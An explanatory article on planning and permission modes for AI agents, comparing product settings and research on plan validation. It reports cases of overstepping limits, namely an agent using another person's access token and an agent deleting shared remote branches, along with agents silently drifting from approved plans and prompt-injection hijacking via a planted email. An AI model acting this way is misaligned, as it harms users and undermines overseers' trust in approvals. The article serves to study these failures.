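# Autonomous, Assisted and Supervised Planning Modes for AI Agents

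## What a planning mode is and what the three modes do

A planning mode is an AI agent setting that determines who writes the plan for a task, who may change it, and who, if anyone, must approve it before it takes effect. Products use many names for these settings, and no standard governs them, but three arrangements are common. In autonomous planning, the agent writes the plan and carries it out with no human decision in between. In assisted planning, a person and the agent both contribute to the plan's content. In supervised planning, the agent writes the plan, and a person must approve the plan or its actions before they take effect.

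The choice of mode matters because an agent that misreads a request may act on it, for example by deleting files, before anyone has read its output. When a chatbot makes the same mistake, it produces a bad answer, which the reader can ignore.

### Agents, tool calls and plans

The software developer Willison (2025) defines an agent in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind chatbots. A tool is any program the model can use, such as a file editor or a web browser, and each use is a tool call. The model writes the call as text, and ordinary software executes it and returns the output to the model, which then writes the next call.

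Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* illustrates this loop with a user who wants to submit the receipts from a business trip. (Anthropic develops the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code.) The agent plans to transcribe each photo, pull out the amount and vendor, categorise the expense and submit it. It works through these steps until the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The plan doesn't cover this and the agent doesn't know what the cap is, so it asks whether it may fetch the expense policy from a shared drive, works what it learns into the plan and carries on. The agent keeps planning, acting, observing and replanning until the task is done, and the plan may change along the way.

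In research on automated planning, the word "plan" has an exact meaning. *Large Language Models for Planning* (Cao, Men et al., 2025) defines a planning problem by five things: a set *S* of possible states of the environment, a set *A* of actions, a function *T* that gives the state each action leads to, an initial state, and a set of goal states. A plan is a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁. Starting from the initial state s₀, each action produces the next state, sᵢ₊₁ = T(sᵢ, aᵢ), and the plan solves the problem if the last state, sₙ, is a goal state. The plans that agents show to users are usually looser than this, often a numbered list in ordinary English. The definition is still useful because it identifies where a plan can go wrong, which is in its goal, its assumed starting state, or the assumed effects of its actions.

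Cao and colleagues also separate open-loop from closed-loop planning. An open-loop planner chooses the whole sequence of actions from the initial state alone, whereas a closed-loop planner chooses each action after observing every state so far. A reviewer can read an open-loop plan in full before the agent acts. However, *Understanding the planning of LLM agents* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that one faulty step makes the whole run fail unless some further mechanism adjusts the plan. Closed-loop planning tolerates faults better, though over a long run the agent may drift from the original goal. The agent with the receipts does some of both, so a person who approved its first plan would have approved a forecast of its actions that could still change.

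### Four questions

A reader can tell which of the three modes a setting belongs to by asking who drafts the plan, who may change it, who must approve it before it takes effect, and what checks it if no person does.

| | Autonomous planning | Assisted planning | Supervised planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts the plan? | The agent | A person and the agent | The agent |
| Who may change it? | The agent, at any time | Either of them | The agent, but a changed plan needs approval again; the person can send it back |
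| Whose approval does it need? | Nobody's | The person's, often given simply by starting the run | The person's, for the whole plan or for each tool call |
| What checks it if no person does? | Automated checks, or nothing | Automated checks on whatever follows the drafting | Automated checks on whatever the approvals leave out |

The last row covers automated checks, in which a program or a second model accepts or rejects a plan, an action or a result. These checks have become more important. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from August 2026 a model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user by default in new sessions on most of the company's individual and team subscriptions.

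Supervised planning has two forms, plan approval and action approval. In plan approval, a human decides once on the whole plan before execution starts. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide for developers, calls this pattern "Plan-Validate-Execute" and reserves it for the highest-risk work. In action approval, a human decides on a single tool call before it runs.

The modes overlap. Even in autonomous planning, a person sets the goal and the agent decides how to reach it. Economic research by Anthropic found that in a typical session, people make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. Supervised planning can also become assisted planning partway through, if a user who was asked only to approve or reject the plan rewrites one of its steps.

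A single task can use more than one mode. An agent can execute alone a plan that a person helped write, or it can seek approval for each step of a plan that no person has seen. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment with 248 people and six everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying a credit card bill. The experiment separated planning from execution and varied whether the person could step in at each stage. It helps to ask the four questions separately about the plan and the actions.

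### Three points at which to check

Verification can take place before execution, on the plan; during execution, on each action; or after execution, on the result.

Mistakes are easiest to correct before execution, because nothing has happened yet. But this is also when the reviewer knows least, since the plan rests on the agent's assumptions about files it may not have opened. A check during execution can stop the exact command about to run, but it covers one step at a time, and a series of individually reasonable steps can add up to something nobody wanted. After the run, a reviewer or a test program can compare what happened with what the user asked for. This is the most informative of the three checks, but it comes too late to prevent anything irreversible.

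How long a check can wait depends on whether someone can undo the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which edits to files inside the user's project skip the automated check because the user can review them later in the project's version history. Shell commands and changes outside the project are not exempt.

### Five kinds of failure

The earliest kind of failure is a *misread goal*, in which the agent mistakes what the user wants and may then plan competently for the wrong thing. The request is often part of the cause. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) examined 170 failed agent runs to find the earliest error in each from which the agent never recovered. Among 39 failures on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, a third came from incomplete information about what the user intended, and another 15% came from a plan that did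 not fit the user's intent.

An *invalid plan* is one in which some step cannot run in the state left by the earlier steps, or in which every step runs but the final state is not the goal. A false belief about the starting state is enough to produce one. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that mistakes a shared resource for a test copy. Its plan would have been valid if the resource had been a test copy. Barke and colleagues put misread goals and wrong plans for a correctly understood goal into a single category, but the two need to be separated when choosing a check. A plan validator, which is a program that proves from a formal description of the task whether a plan can be executed and reaches its goal, can expose an invalid plan. It cannot detect a misread goal, because the description it works from already contains the wrong goal.

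*Plan drift* is a difference between the plan that the agent stated, or the user approved, and the actions that the agent carries out. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) extracted 6,623 reports of agent failures from Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. Departures from the expected course of execution made up 11.5% of them. One paraphrased account reads, "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." The complaint is mainly that the agent did not tell the user about the change. In the failed runs that Barke and colleagues studied, ignoring instructions or the plan was the decisive error in 18% to 33% of cases, depending on the setting. Not all drift is bad, since an agent that replans after an unexpected error has also drifted. Mittal and colleagues have a separate category, with 0.5% of reports, for agents that fail to adapt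 when circumstances change.

*Overreach* is an action that serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised. Users rarely list what is off-limits, as *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) observes, so the agent has to infer the limits from context and can do damage while completing the task. In Anthropic's internal trials of the model Claude Opus 4.6, a user wanted the agent to open a pull request (a proposal to merge new code) on the code-hosting site GitHub, but the agent was not logged in. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched the system, found an access token that it knew belonged to somebody else, and used it. The plan worked and served the user's goal, but the user had not authorised the use of that token. In the Reddit reports, work outside the task's scope accounts for 7.5%, and consequential actions taken without asking account for another 4.2%.

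*Hijacking*, which the security literature calls prompt injection, happens when an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, and these redirect it from the user's task to the attacker's. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that searches an inbox and finds an email with instructions to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. Such instructions usually reach the agent in the middle of a run, when a person may already have approved a sound plan.

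Anthropic lists one other cause of dangerous actions, a model pursuing its own goal. It has no separate heading here because it is a motive, and whoever checks the run would still see it as a departure from the plan or an action beyond the user's authority. Anthropic's defence is to block the action, whatever the cause.

The Reddit percentages measure what people complain about. Mittal and colleagues say these figures do not estimate how often each failure occurs. When the team surveyed 73 experienced users, the ranking of failures by reported experience was unrelated to the ranking on Reddit. Participants also thought the failures they rated most severe were the hardest to notice, which is a problem for any planning mode that relies on a person to catch mistakes.

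### One request in three modes

Programmers keep code in repositories, where a branch is a separate line of work that they can later merge into the main one. Branches exist as local copies on a programmer's machine and as remote copies on a server the whole team shares. Deleting a remote branch removes it for everyone, while deleting a local branch affects only that machine.

Anthropic reports a case from its internal incident log in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic holds that the request did not authorise this, because it was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches. Anthropic describes the case as both a misinterpreted instruction and overeagerness, which are two of the five kinds of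 failure. It is unclear from the instruction which one applies. The agent misread the goal if the user meant only local branches, but it overreached if the user wanted the old branches gone everywhere and expected to be asked first.

Suppose first that the agent works in autonomous mode. It drafts a plan (list the branches, select the old ones, delete them) and runs it before anyone can object. A plan validator would find nothing wrong, because every step can run and the plan leaves no old branches. The first chance to catch the mistake is an automated check on the delete command. Anthropic's check receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and under its rules anything the agent chose for itself is unauthorised, so a request to clean up branches does not cover a mass deletion. Without such a check, the mistake can be found only after the branches are deleted. Software tests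 would probably still pass, since the main line of code has not changed, and the person who notices may be a colleague looking for last month's work.

In assisted mode, the user sees the plan while it is still a draft and can add what the request left out, namely that the agent should touch only local branches that have already been merged. This is the earliest point at which anyone could catch the error, and only the user knows what "old branches" was supposed to mean. If neither the user nor the agent thinks to raise the distinction, the ambiguity carries over into a plan that both have endorsed. Even if the draft is good, the agent may still depart from it and act on remote branches once it is running.

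Plan approval, a form of supervised planning, depends heavily on how specific the agent's plan is. "Delete stale branches" repeats the ambiguity in the user's request, so the user will likely approve it. The agent could describe the same tool calls as "Delete 14 stale branches from the shared server", which would let the user see the mistake.

With action approval, the user sees the commands themselves. The agent first asks to list remote branches, which is harmless, although an alert user might wonder why it is looking there. It then asks to run the deletion command, which names the shared server. This is the clearest evidence the user will get and the last chance to stop the deletion, but it helps only if the user can read the command and does read it. The command may contain only the matching pattern and not the names of the branches it will remove. It also arrives in a stream of similar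 requests, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of those.

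## How frameworks and researchers draw the distinction

No standard defines the names of the planning modes, and researchers and software makers have made similar distinctions for different purposes. As a result, the same term can describe arrangements with little in common.

### Who assists whom

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues drew an early three-way distinction between planning modes for language models, named autonomous, heuristic and human-in-the-loop. They used these modes to test how well a model could plan alone and how useful its plans were to another planner. The problems came from Blocksworld, a standard test in which the planner must arrange coloured blocks in a given stack and may pick up a block only if nothing sits on top of it.

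In the autonomous mode, the model received the rules, a few solved examples and a new problem, and wrote a plan without help. In the heuristic mode, the team passed the model's plan to LPG, a conventional planning program that finds and repairs flaws in a plan using a correct description of the domain. In the human-in-the-loop mode, people received the model's plan and solved the problem themselves. About 3% of the autonomous plans worked, and seeing the model's plans modestly improved people's accuracy.

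In this experiment, "autonomous" meant only that the model wrote a plan and a program checked it. No agent carried out the plan. No person approved plans in any of the three modes, so the study has no counterpart to supervised planning.

In the other two modes, the model assists another planner. Valmeekam and colleagues' reason for this arrangement is that a model may be good at suggesting plausible plans across many domains even if it can't guarantee that any of them is correct. The other planner then turns the suggestion into a plan that works. In the branch-deletion example, the user instead helped the agent by supplying a restriction that its draft lacked.

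Both arrangements count as assisted planning, but different parties are responsible for the final version. A person helped by a model can discard a bad suggestion and start again, whereas an agent's draft stands except where the person helping it notices a problem.

### Scales with more than three steps

In 1978, long before language models existed, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a scale of ten levels of automation for dividing work between people and computers, in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the lowest level, the human does everything up to handing the job to the computer to implement. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves, which is close to supervised planning as defined here. At level 6, the computer announces the action early enough for the human to stop it. From level 7 upwards, the computer does the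 whole job, and the levels differ mainly in what it tells the human afterwards.

Level 6 doesn't clearly fit any of the three planning modes, because the system proceeds unless the person objects. The higher levels would all count as autonomous, although a person who always receives a report can find a mistake sooner than one who must ask for one.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to act without its user's involvement. It proposes five levels for present-day agents, each named after the user's role. From least to most autonomous, the user is an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

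They illustrate the roles with a research task about the use of generative AI in the United States. A user acting as an operator does the long-term planning, and the agent suggests search terms when the user opens a browser and completes lines of code when the user starts analysing data. A user acting as a collaborator edits the steps of the agent's draft plan directly, keeps some of the work, such as forming hypotheses, and can take over the agent's share at any time.

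A consultant has less control, because the agent again drafts a plan, but a user who wants to drop the quantitative analysis must ask the agent to rewrite the plan and may be unable to take over the work. An approver steps in only when the agent needs consent or cannot continue alone, while an observer watches the agent work.

The collaborator role corresponds to assisted planning, the approver role to a form of supervised planning, and the observer role to autonomous planning. The operator and consultant roles are harder to place. An operator writes the plan and the agent helps with single steps, but all three planning modes assume that the agent writes at least part of the plan. A consultant falls between assisted and supervised planning. Feedback such as "Leave out the quantitative analysis" changes the plan's content, which suggests assisted planning, but the user has to send the draft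 back for the agent to change, as in supervised planning.

Feng and colleagues place the approver at level 4 of their scale, two levels above the collaborator, because someone who only grants permission does little of the work. Product menus, by contrast, usually present frequent approval as the most cautious choice. The scale measures the user's share of the task, while the menus rank modes by how often the agent must stop. An agent that pauses before every command could therefore count as highly autonomous on the scale and tightly restricted in the menu.

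Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities. A designer can require a strong agent to consult its user before each action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. They also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, even if it can work all day without supervision. Agent products restrict both autonomy and agency, often within a single setting.

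### What current products offer

Google's coding product Antigravity once had presets that almost matched the three planning modes. Google (2025) introduced it in November 2025 as a platform for agents that plan, execute and verify complex tasks. Kasadara's *Google Antigravity Agentic Development Platform Setup Guide* (2026) describes an initial choice that included agent-driven development, in which the agent takes the lead; agent-assisted development, in which it works alongside the developer and occasionally requests a review; and a review-driven option.

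According to a guide from the company Altamira, these presets, along with a custom one, combined a policy on terminal commands with a policy on reviews. The guide recommended the agent-assisted preset. "Assisted" here meant that the agent helped a developer and sometimes asked for review, not that the two wrote a plan together.

Two of the names, review-driven and agent-driven development, were still in use in August 2026. Flutter's *Google Antigravity*, part of the documentation for Google's app-building toolkit, recommended review-driven development, which it defined as the user approving each command. Agent-driven development let commands run without approval, except for any the user listed, such as the command that removes files. Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE*, a tutorial for the version built into a code editor, also told new users to choose the review-driven preset.

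By 30 October 2026 the main menu had changed. Agentpedia's *Antigravity Auto Mode & Auto-Accept*, a third-party guide that reports Google's documentation, lists four permission presets: Request Review, Default, Auto and Turbo. None of the original three names remains, and plan review has moved to a separate setting.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* defines Claude Code's six permission modes by what the agent may do without asking the user. In manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The acceptEdits mode allows file edits and common file operations without asking. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions. The remaining modes are plan, dontAsk and bypassPermissions.

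AutoGen, a Microsoft framework in which agents exchange messages, gave each agent a human-input setting in version 0.2. With "never", the software does not request human input. With "terminate", it requests input when the conversation is about to end, and the person can end it or send the agents back to work. With "always", it waits for a person at every turn. The person replies in free text, so they can use the same pause to approve the work, correct it or give a new instruction.

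The 2025 versions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had one setting for when the agent must ask for approval and another for its sandbox, an environment that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach.

The table compares these designs on the four defining questions. It also includes the plan mode of CoCo Desktop, a coding agent described in Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*. "Not set" means the setting does not determine the answer.

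| Setting and date | Who drafts the plan? | Who may change it? | Whose approval is needed? | What checks or limits the agent if no person does? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen 0.2, human input (2023) | Not set | The person, when the software asks for input | Nobody's, the person's at the end, or the person's at every turn | Not set |
| Codex, approval policy (2025) | Not set | Not set | The person's for untrusted commands, the person's when the agent asks, or nobody's | The sandbox, through its own setting |
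| Antigravity, older presets (January to August 2026) | Not set | Not set | The person's for each command (review-driven), sometimes (agent-assisted), or only for listed commands (agent-driven) | Not set |
| Antigravity, permission presets (October 2026) | Not set | Not set | The person's for every command (Request Review) or for commands outside the sandbox (Default); usually nobody's for commands (Auto, Turbo) | The sandbox (Default, Auto) and an automated review outside it (Auto) |
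| Antigravity, plan review (October 2026) | The agent | The agent, after comments from the person | The person's for every plan, the person's when the agent thinks review worthwhile, or nobody's | Not set |
| CoCo Desktop, plan mode (August 2026) | The agent | Either | The person's, by pressing Build | A read-only restriction until then |
| Claude Code, manual (December 2026) | Not set | Not set | The person's for most edits, commands and network access | Not set |
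| Claude Code, acceptEdits (December 2026) | Not set | Not set | The person's for most commands, but not for edits | Not set |
| Claude Code, plan (December 2026) | The agent | Not set | The person's for most actions beyond reading | The classifier, for commands, where auto mode is available |
| Claude Code, auto (December 2026) | Not set | Not set | Nobody's for most actions | The classifier |
| Claude Code, dontAsk (December 2026) | Not set | Not set | Nobody's during the run | A list of permitted tools; the software refuses most other actions |
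| Claude Code, bypassPermissions (December 2026) | Not set | Not set | Nobody's, with a few exceptions | Rules that block particular tools |

The first two columns are nearly empty because most of these settings control whether the agent may act. The agent usually drafts the plan under all of them, but few require a plan.

Three of Claude Code's modes (auto, dontAsk and bypassPermissions) count as autonomous, but they restrict the agent in very different ways. In auto mode, a second model can reject an action. In dontAsk mode, the agent can use little beyond what somebody permitted beforehand. In bypassPermissions mode, almost everything runs, which is why Anthropic recommends it only for isolated machines. Calling a mode "autonomous" doesn't convey these differences, so a useful description of a setting must also answer the fourth question.

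Antigravity's Default preset lets the agent run any command in the sandbox without asking, so nobody has judged whether the command is right. The sandbox only limits the damage a wrong command can do. In Feng and colleagues' terms, it restricts the agent's agency but not its autonomy.

### Why the labels mislead

The most common confusion is between approving a plan and permitting an action. In May 2026, Google's *Agent Modes / Settings* described three independent settings for Antigravity. The first let the user choose between Planning, in which the agent could plan before executing, and Fast, in which it executed the task directly. The second was a review policy that determined whether the agent stopped for the user to read its plan, with the options Always Proceed, Agent Decides and Request Review. The third applied to terminal commands and could be Off, Auto or Turbo.

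If a user chooses Planning, Always Proceed and Off, the agent may write a plan and start on it without approval, but it needs permission for every terminal command that is not on an approved list. A user who chooses Planning, Request Review and Turbo reads the plan before work begins, and then every command runs unless it is on a blocked list. Both users could fairly say that they supervise the agent. The first could stop a bad command but might never see the overall approach, while the second would see the approach but miss a departure from it.

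The review policy also has an option, Agent Decides, that fits none of the three modes. It lets the agent choose whether a human needs to review its plan. Agentpedia reports that the newer Plan Review Policy keeps a similar choice. Planning is supervised if the agent submits its plan and autonomous if it doesn't, so the user can't tell from the setting which mode will apply to the next task. An agent that has misread the goal may also not realize that its plan needs review.

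Product designers have sometimes combined plan approval with tool permissions and later separated them. Antigravity's command-line tool has a switch for skipping permission prompts. According to Agentpedia, the switch also approved the agent's plan automatically until version 1.3.2, which limited it to tool permissions. Before the update, users who only wanted to skip questions about commands also gave up plan review. Anyone who relied on automatic plan approval would find the agent waiting for approval after the update.

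Approving a plan does not always approve the actions in it. In Google's tutorial for Antigravity 2.0, the user asks for a plan, reads it and presses Proceed, but the agent may still request permissions before it can continue. By contrast, pressing Build in Snowflake's CoCo Desktop returns the application to Agent mode, in which the agent has full access to its tools, and starts the steps in order.

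"Plan mode" is an especially unreliable label because it can refer mainly to a restriction on the agent or to an instruction to plan. Anthropic's list of modes defines it by what the agent may do without asking permission, which is to read files and, where auto mode is available, run commands that the classifier approves. This limits the agent while it explores but does not establish that a person has approved a plan. In CoCo Desktop, plan mode blocks changes to files and also produces a written plan with steps, a method of verification and a list of critical files. Agentpedia reports that plan mode in Antigravity's command-line tool adds a planning command to the user's request so that the agent outlines its steps before writing code.

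Whether plan mode is assisted or supervised can depend on what the user does with the plan. Snowflake lets users edit the plan file before pressing Build, and the agent then follows the edited version. Users who press Build without editing have only approved the plan, but rewriting a step makes them collaborators. Antigravity's editor lets users comment on the plan, and the agent revises it based on their comments. This makes the user's role closer to a consultant's, although both products present the process as reviewing a plan.

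Other names are misleading in simpler ways. In Claude Code's configuration, "default" means manual mode, even though sessions now usually start in auto mode. The Antigravity app's Default preset lets commands run inside the sandbox without asking, whereas the default mode of its command-line tool asks before running terminal commands. Claude Code's dontAsk mode usually refuses actions that would otherwise prompt the user, although its name sounds permissive.

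A mode's name also doesn't indicate its scope. Claude Code applies a permission mode to a session, and the user can change it partway through. Separate rules can block a tool or require a prompt for it, even in bypassPermissions mode. Antigravity has a global preset that a single project can override. The terminal program Warp has separate permissions for applying code changes, reading files, creating plans and executing commands, so an agent could be free to create plans but need approval to execute commands.

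The person using an agent may not be the one who chooses how autonomously it works. Google Cloud's *Configure AI developer tools settings* describes controls that an administrator sets for an organisation's developers. In August 2026, the default settings let agents run terminal commands without asking for approval, but blocked them from accessing files outside their working folders and from running JavaScript in the browser.

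## Autonomous planning: testing a plan without a human reviewer

In autonomous planning, no person reads the plan before the agent acts on it, so any evidence that the plan will work must come from software. The strongest evidence is a proof, which requires a formal description of the task. Most agent tasks have no such description, so developers rely on weaker checks.

### What it takes to prove a plan correct

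Researchers usually write formal task descriptions in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). In PDDL, a state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, such as "block A is on the table". Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can run, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The goal is a set of facts that must be true when the plan ends.

Write pre(a) for the preconditions of an action a, add(a) for the facts it makes true and del(a) for the facts it makes false. The action can run in a state s only if s contains everything in pre(a). It then leads to the state

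T(s, a) = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

which is the old state with the deleted facts taken out and the new ones put in. A plan a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ is valid if pre(aᵢ) ⊆ sᵢ at every step and the final state sₙ contains every fact in the goal.

A plan validator works through this calculation one action at a time. Most of the studies discussed below use a validator called VAL. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) explains that VAL's feedback names the first action that cannot run and its missing preconditions. If every action can run but the plan does not reach the goal, the feedback lists the missing goal facts.

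Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle from the previous section, has four actions. A block is "clear" if nothing sits on it, and the robot hand holds one block at a time.

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table, X is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds X | X is on the table, X is clear, the hand is empty |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table, X is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
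| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X, Y is clear | X is on Y, X is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds X, Y is clear |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y, X is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds X, Y is clear | X is on Y, X is clear, the hand is empty |

Suppose block C sits on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Here are two plans for building it.

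| Step | Top-first plan | Bottom-first plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Unstack C from A |
| 2 | Put down C | Put down C |
| 3 | Pick up A | Pick up B |
| 4 | Stack A on B | Stack B on C |
| 5 | Pick up B (rejected: B is not clear) | Pick up A |
| 6 | Stack B on C | Stack A on B (goal reached) |

The validator rejects the top-first plan at step 5. Stacking A on B at step 4 made "B is clear" false, and the hand can pick up B only if B is clear. The validator accepts the bottom-first plan because every precondition holds and the final state contains both goal facts. If the top-first plan had stopped after step 4, all its actions could have run, but the validator would still have rejected it because B was not on C.

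Both plans contain the same six actions, and each action looks like progress towards the goal. Someone skimming the top-first plan could easily miss the problem, because only the order of the actions is wrong.

If a plan fails the test, the task may still be possible, since another plan may work. To prove that no plan exists, a program has to rule out every route to the goal, which takes much more computation than checking one plan.

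### The LLM-Modulo loop

A language model can respond to a rejection by trying again. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) built a general design around this in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. The model suggests plans and separate programs, called critics, decide whether they are acceptable. The loop runs as follows:

1. The model receives the task and proposes a complete plan.
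2. A translator, which can also be a language model, rewrites the plan in the format each critic needs.
3. The critics test the plan. Hard critics check correctness, for example whether every action can run or whether the timetable works. Soft critics assess things like style and the user's preferences, and may themselves be language models.
4. If all the hard critics accept the plan, the loop can end and pass it to the user or to the software that will carry it out.
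5. If a critic objects, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt and the model proposes another plan. The loop stops without an accepted plan if it reaches a fixed number of rounds.

In the blocks example, the objection to the top-first plan would be that step 5 cannot run because B is not clear. The model might then swap the order and have its second plan accepted.

Before the loop starts, an expert helps write the formal description once for each type of task, and a user clarifies each individual problem. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the loop, partly because reviewing every draft would take too much time. They also worry about the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner. A person who keeps prompting a model until its plan looks right may be doing the planning without realising it.

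The loop guarantees that any plan it accepts has passed every hard critic. If VAL is one of them, the plan is valid according to the task description. This property is called soundness, and its usefulness depends on how accurate the description is. The guarantee also assumes that the translator preserved the plan's meaning, that the critics cover every requirement that matters, and that nothing relevant changes before the agent acts.

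The loop may not find a plan, because the critics can only choose among the model's suggestions. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on problems it had failed at the first attempt. With feedback from VAL and a limit of 15 rounds, it solved 41 of 50 Blocksworld problems and 35 of 50 in Logistics, a domain about delivering packages by truck and plane. When the team disguised the names in Blocksworld, it solved only 5 of 50. VAL worked equally well in all three cases, but GPT-4 rarely produced a good plan in the disguised version.

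The detail of the feedback seems to matter less than its accuracy. In the self-critique study, Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved 37 of 50 Blocksworld problems when VAL's feedback showed only whether each plan was valid. It solved 43 whether the feedback included just the first error or every error. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) reports good performance with no critique when the model made many guesses and a sound verifier picked out a correct one.

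### Can current models write valid plans?

The 3% success rate in the previous section came from GPT-3-era models. In a later version of the study, Valmeekam and colleagues found that about 12% of GPT-4's plans were valid on average. With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 34% of Blocksworld problems and 14% of Logistics problems. By comparison, 39 of 50 people solved a Blocksworld problem picked at random from the same set.

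GPT-4's score fell to about 4% when Valmeekam and colleagues replaced the names of actions and facts with misleading ones, so that "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". The rules were otherwise identical, so the change would not affect a conventional planner. The researchers concluded that the model was matching familiar patterns rather than reasoning from the rules.

Even so, many of the invalid plans were useful starting points. The conventional planner LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps to turn GPT-4's Blocksworld plans into valid ones, compared with 15.8 when it started with no plan and 20.1 when it started with a random plan. In Logistics, it needed 51.3 steps with GPT-4's plan and 77.5 without it. In the disguised version of Blocksworld, however, LPG took slightly longer with GPT-4's plan than with no plan.

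Newer models do far better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems from eight domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some were much harder than the early tests, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld, compared with at most five in the usual benchmark. The models had no tools, and VAL checked every plan. The comparison included conventional planners, each with 30 minutes per problem, and a second version of the problems with all names replaced by random strings.

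| Planner or model | Solved, normal names (of 360) | Solved, random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner, 2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The early claim that language models cannot plan no longer holds for problems of this kind. Memory of similar problems may explain part of the improvement, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the domains despite the random names. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems with random names than with normal ones.

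The case for an external validator is still strong. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced no valid plan for 115 of the 360 problems, and nothing in a model's output guarantees that a given plan is valid. Corrêa and colleagues used VAL to discard the invalid plans. Conventional planners also still need much less computation, often solving a problem in seconds on a single processor core, and they are still clearly better at finding the shortest possible plan.

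These problems came with complete PDDL descriptions, which agents rarely get. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) gave models tasks in ordinary English and used hidden PDDL versions to check their plans. GPT-4o did best, solving 31 of 40 solvable tasks when prompted to reason step by step. Of the failed plans, 89% contained an action that could not run, the same fault as in the top-first plan. The study tested four older models without special training in reasoning, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

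The study also included ten tasks with no solution, such as a delivery to a city whose only truck was missing. The models recognised that these tasks were impossible in 32 of 360 attempts. They wrongly declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts. In an LLM-Modulo loop, a model that did not recognise an impossible task would keep proposing plans until it ran out of rounds, and the user would not know whether the task was impossible or the model had failed to find a solution. Without a validator, the agent would start carrying out a plan that could not succeed.

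The same models did worse when they chose actions one at a time without having to write a full plan first. GPT-4o's best score fell from 77.5% to 40%, under a rule that any impossible action ended the attempt. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that this loss was avoidable in their setup, because an agent could always gather the task details, write a complete plan and then follow it. This is a reason to make an agent write a plan even if no person will read it, since a program can then check the whole plan before the first action.

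### What replaces a formal model

To describe the earlier branch clean-up formally, someone would have to define "old" and decide when deletion is allowed. The most important precondition is that no colleague still needs the branch, and the server has no record of that. Shell commands are even harder to describe, because a single command can start a program with almost any effect.

Some details also become available only while the agent is working. In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues use a conventional planner to write a travel plan and language-model agents to make the bookings. A planning model that listed every airline, departure time and layover would be too large to use, and the agent has to search for flights before it knows which ones exist. The planner therefore uses broad steps such as "book a flight". Its plan may be valid at that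 level and still fail if, say, the agent books a flight that lands too late for the hotel's check-in. To handle such conflicts, the system checks each booking after the agent makes it and replans if necessary.

Formal descriptions make the most sense for recurring tasks, because an expert can write one description and reuse it. A language model can draft the preconditions and effects for the expert to correct. For a one-off request, writing the description could take longer than doing the task.

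A constraint checker is a simpler option, since it tests a plan against particular rules without modelling the whole task. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a travel-planning test in which the best prompting methods with GPT-3.5-Turbo met all the requirements only 0.7% of the time. Adding checkers for rules such as the user's budget, in a loop of up to ten rounds, raised performance to about six times the baseline. But a checker enforces only the rules it is given, so it will accept a visit to a closed museum if no rule covers opening hours.

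Software tests are the obvious choice for coding agents, and Kambhampati and colleagues count them among the hard critics. But tests need code to run, and a plan written in English contains none, so the agent must first carry out the plan, preferably in a disposable copy of the project. The tests therefore check the result more than the plan, and they don't detect errors in behaviour they don't cover.

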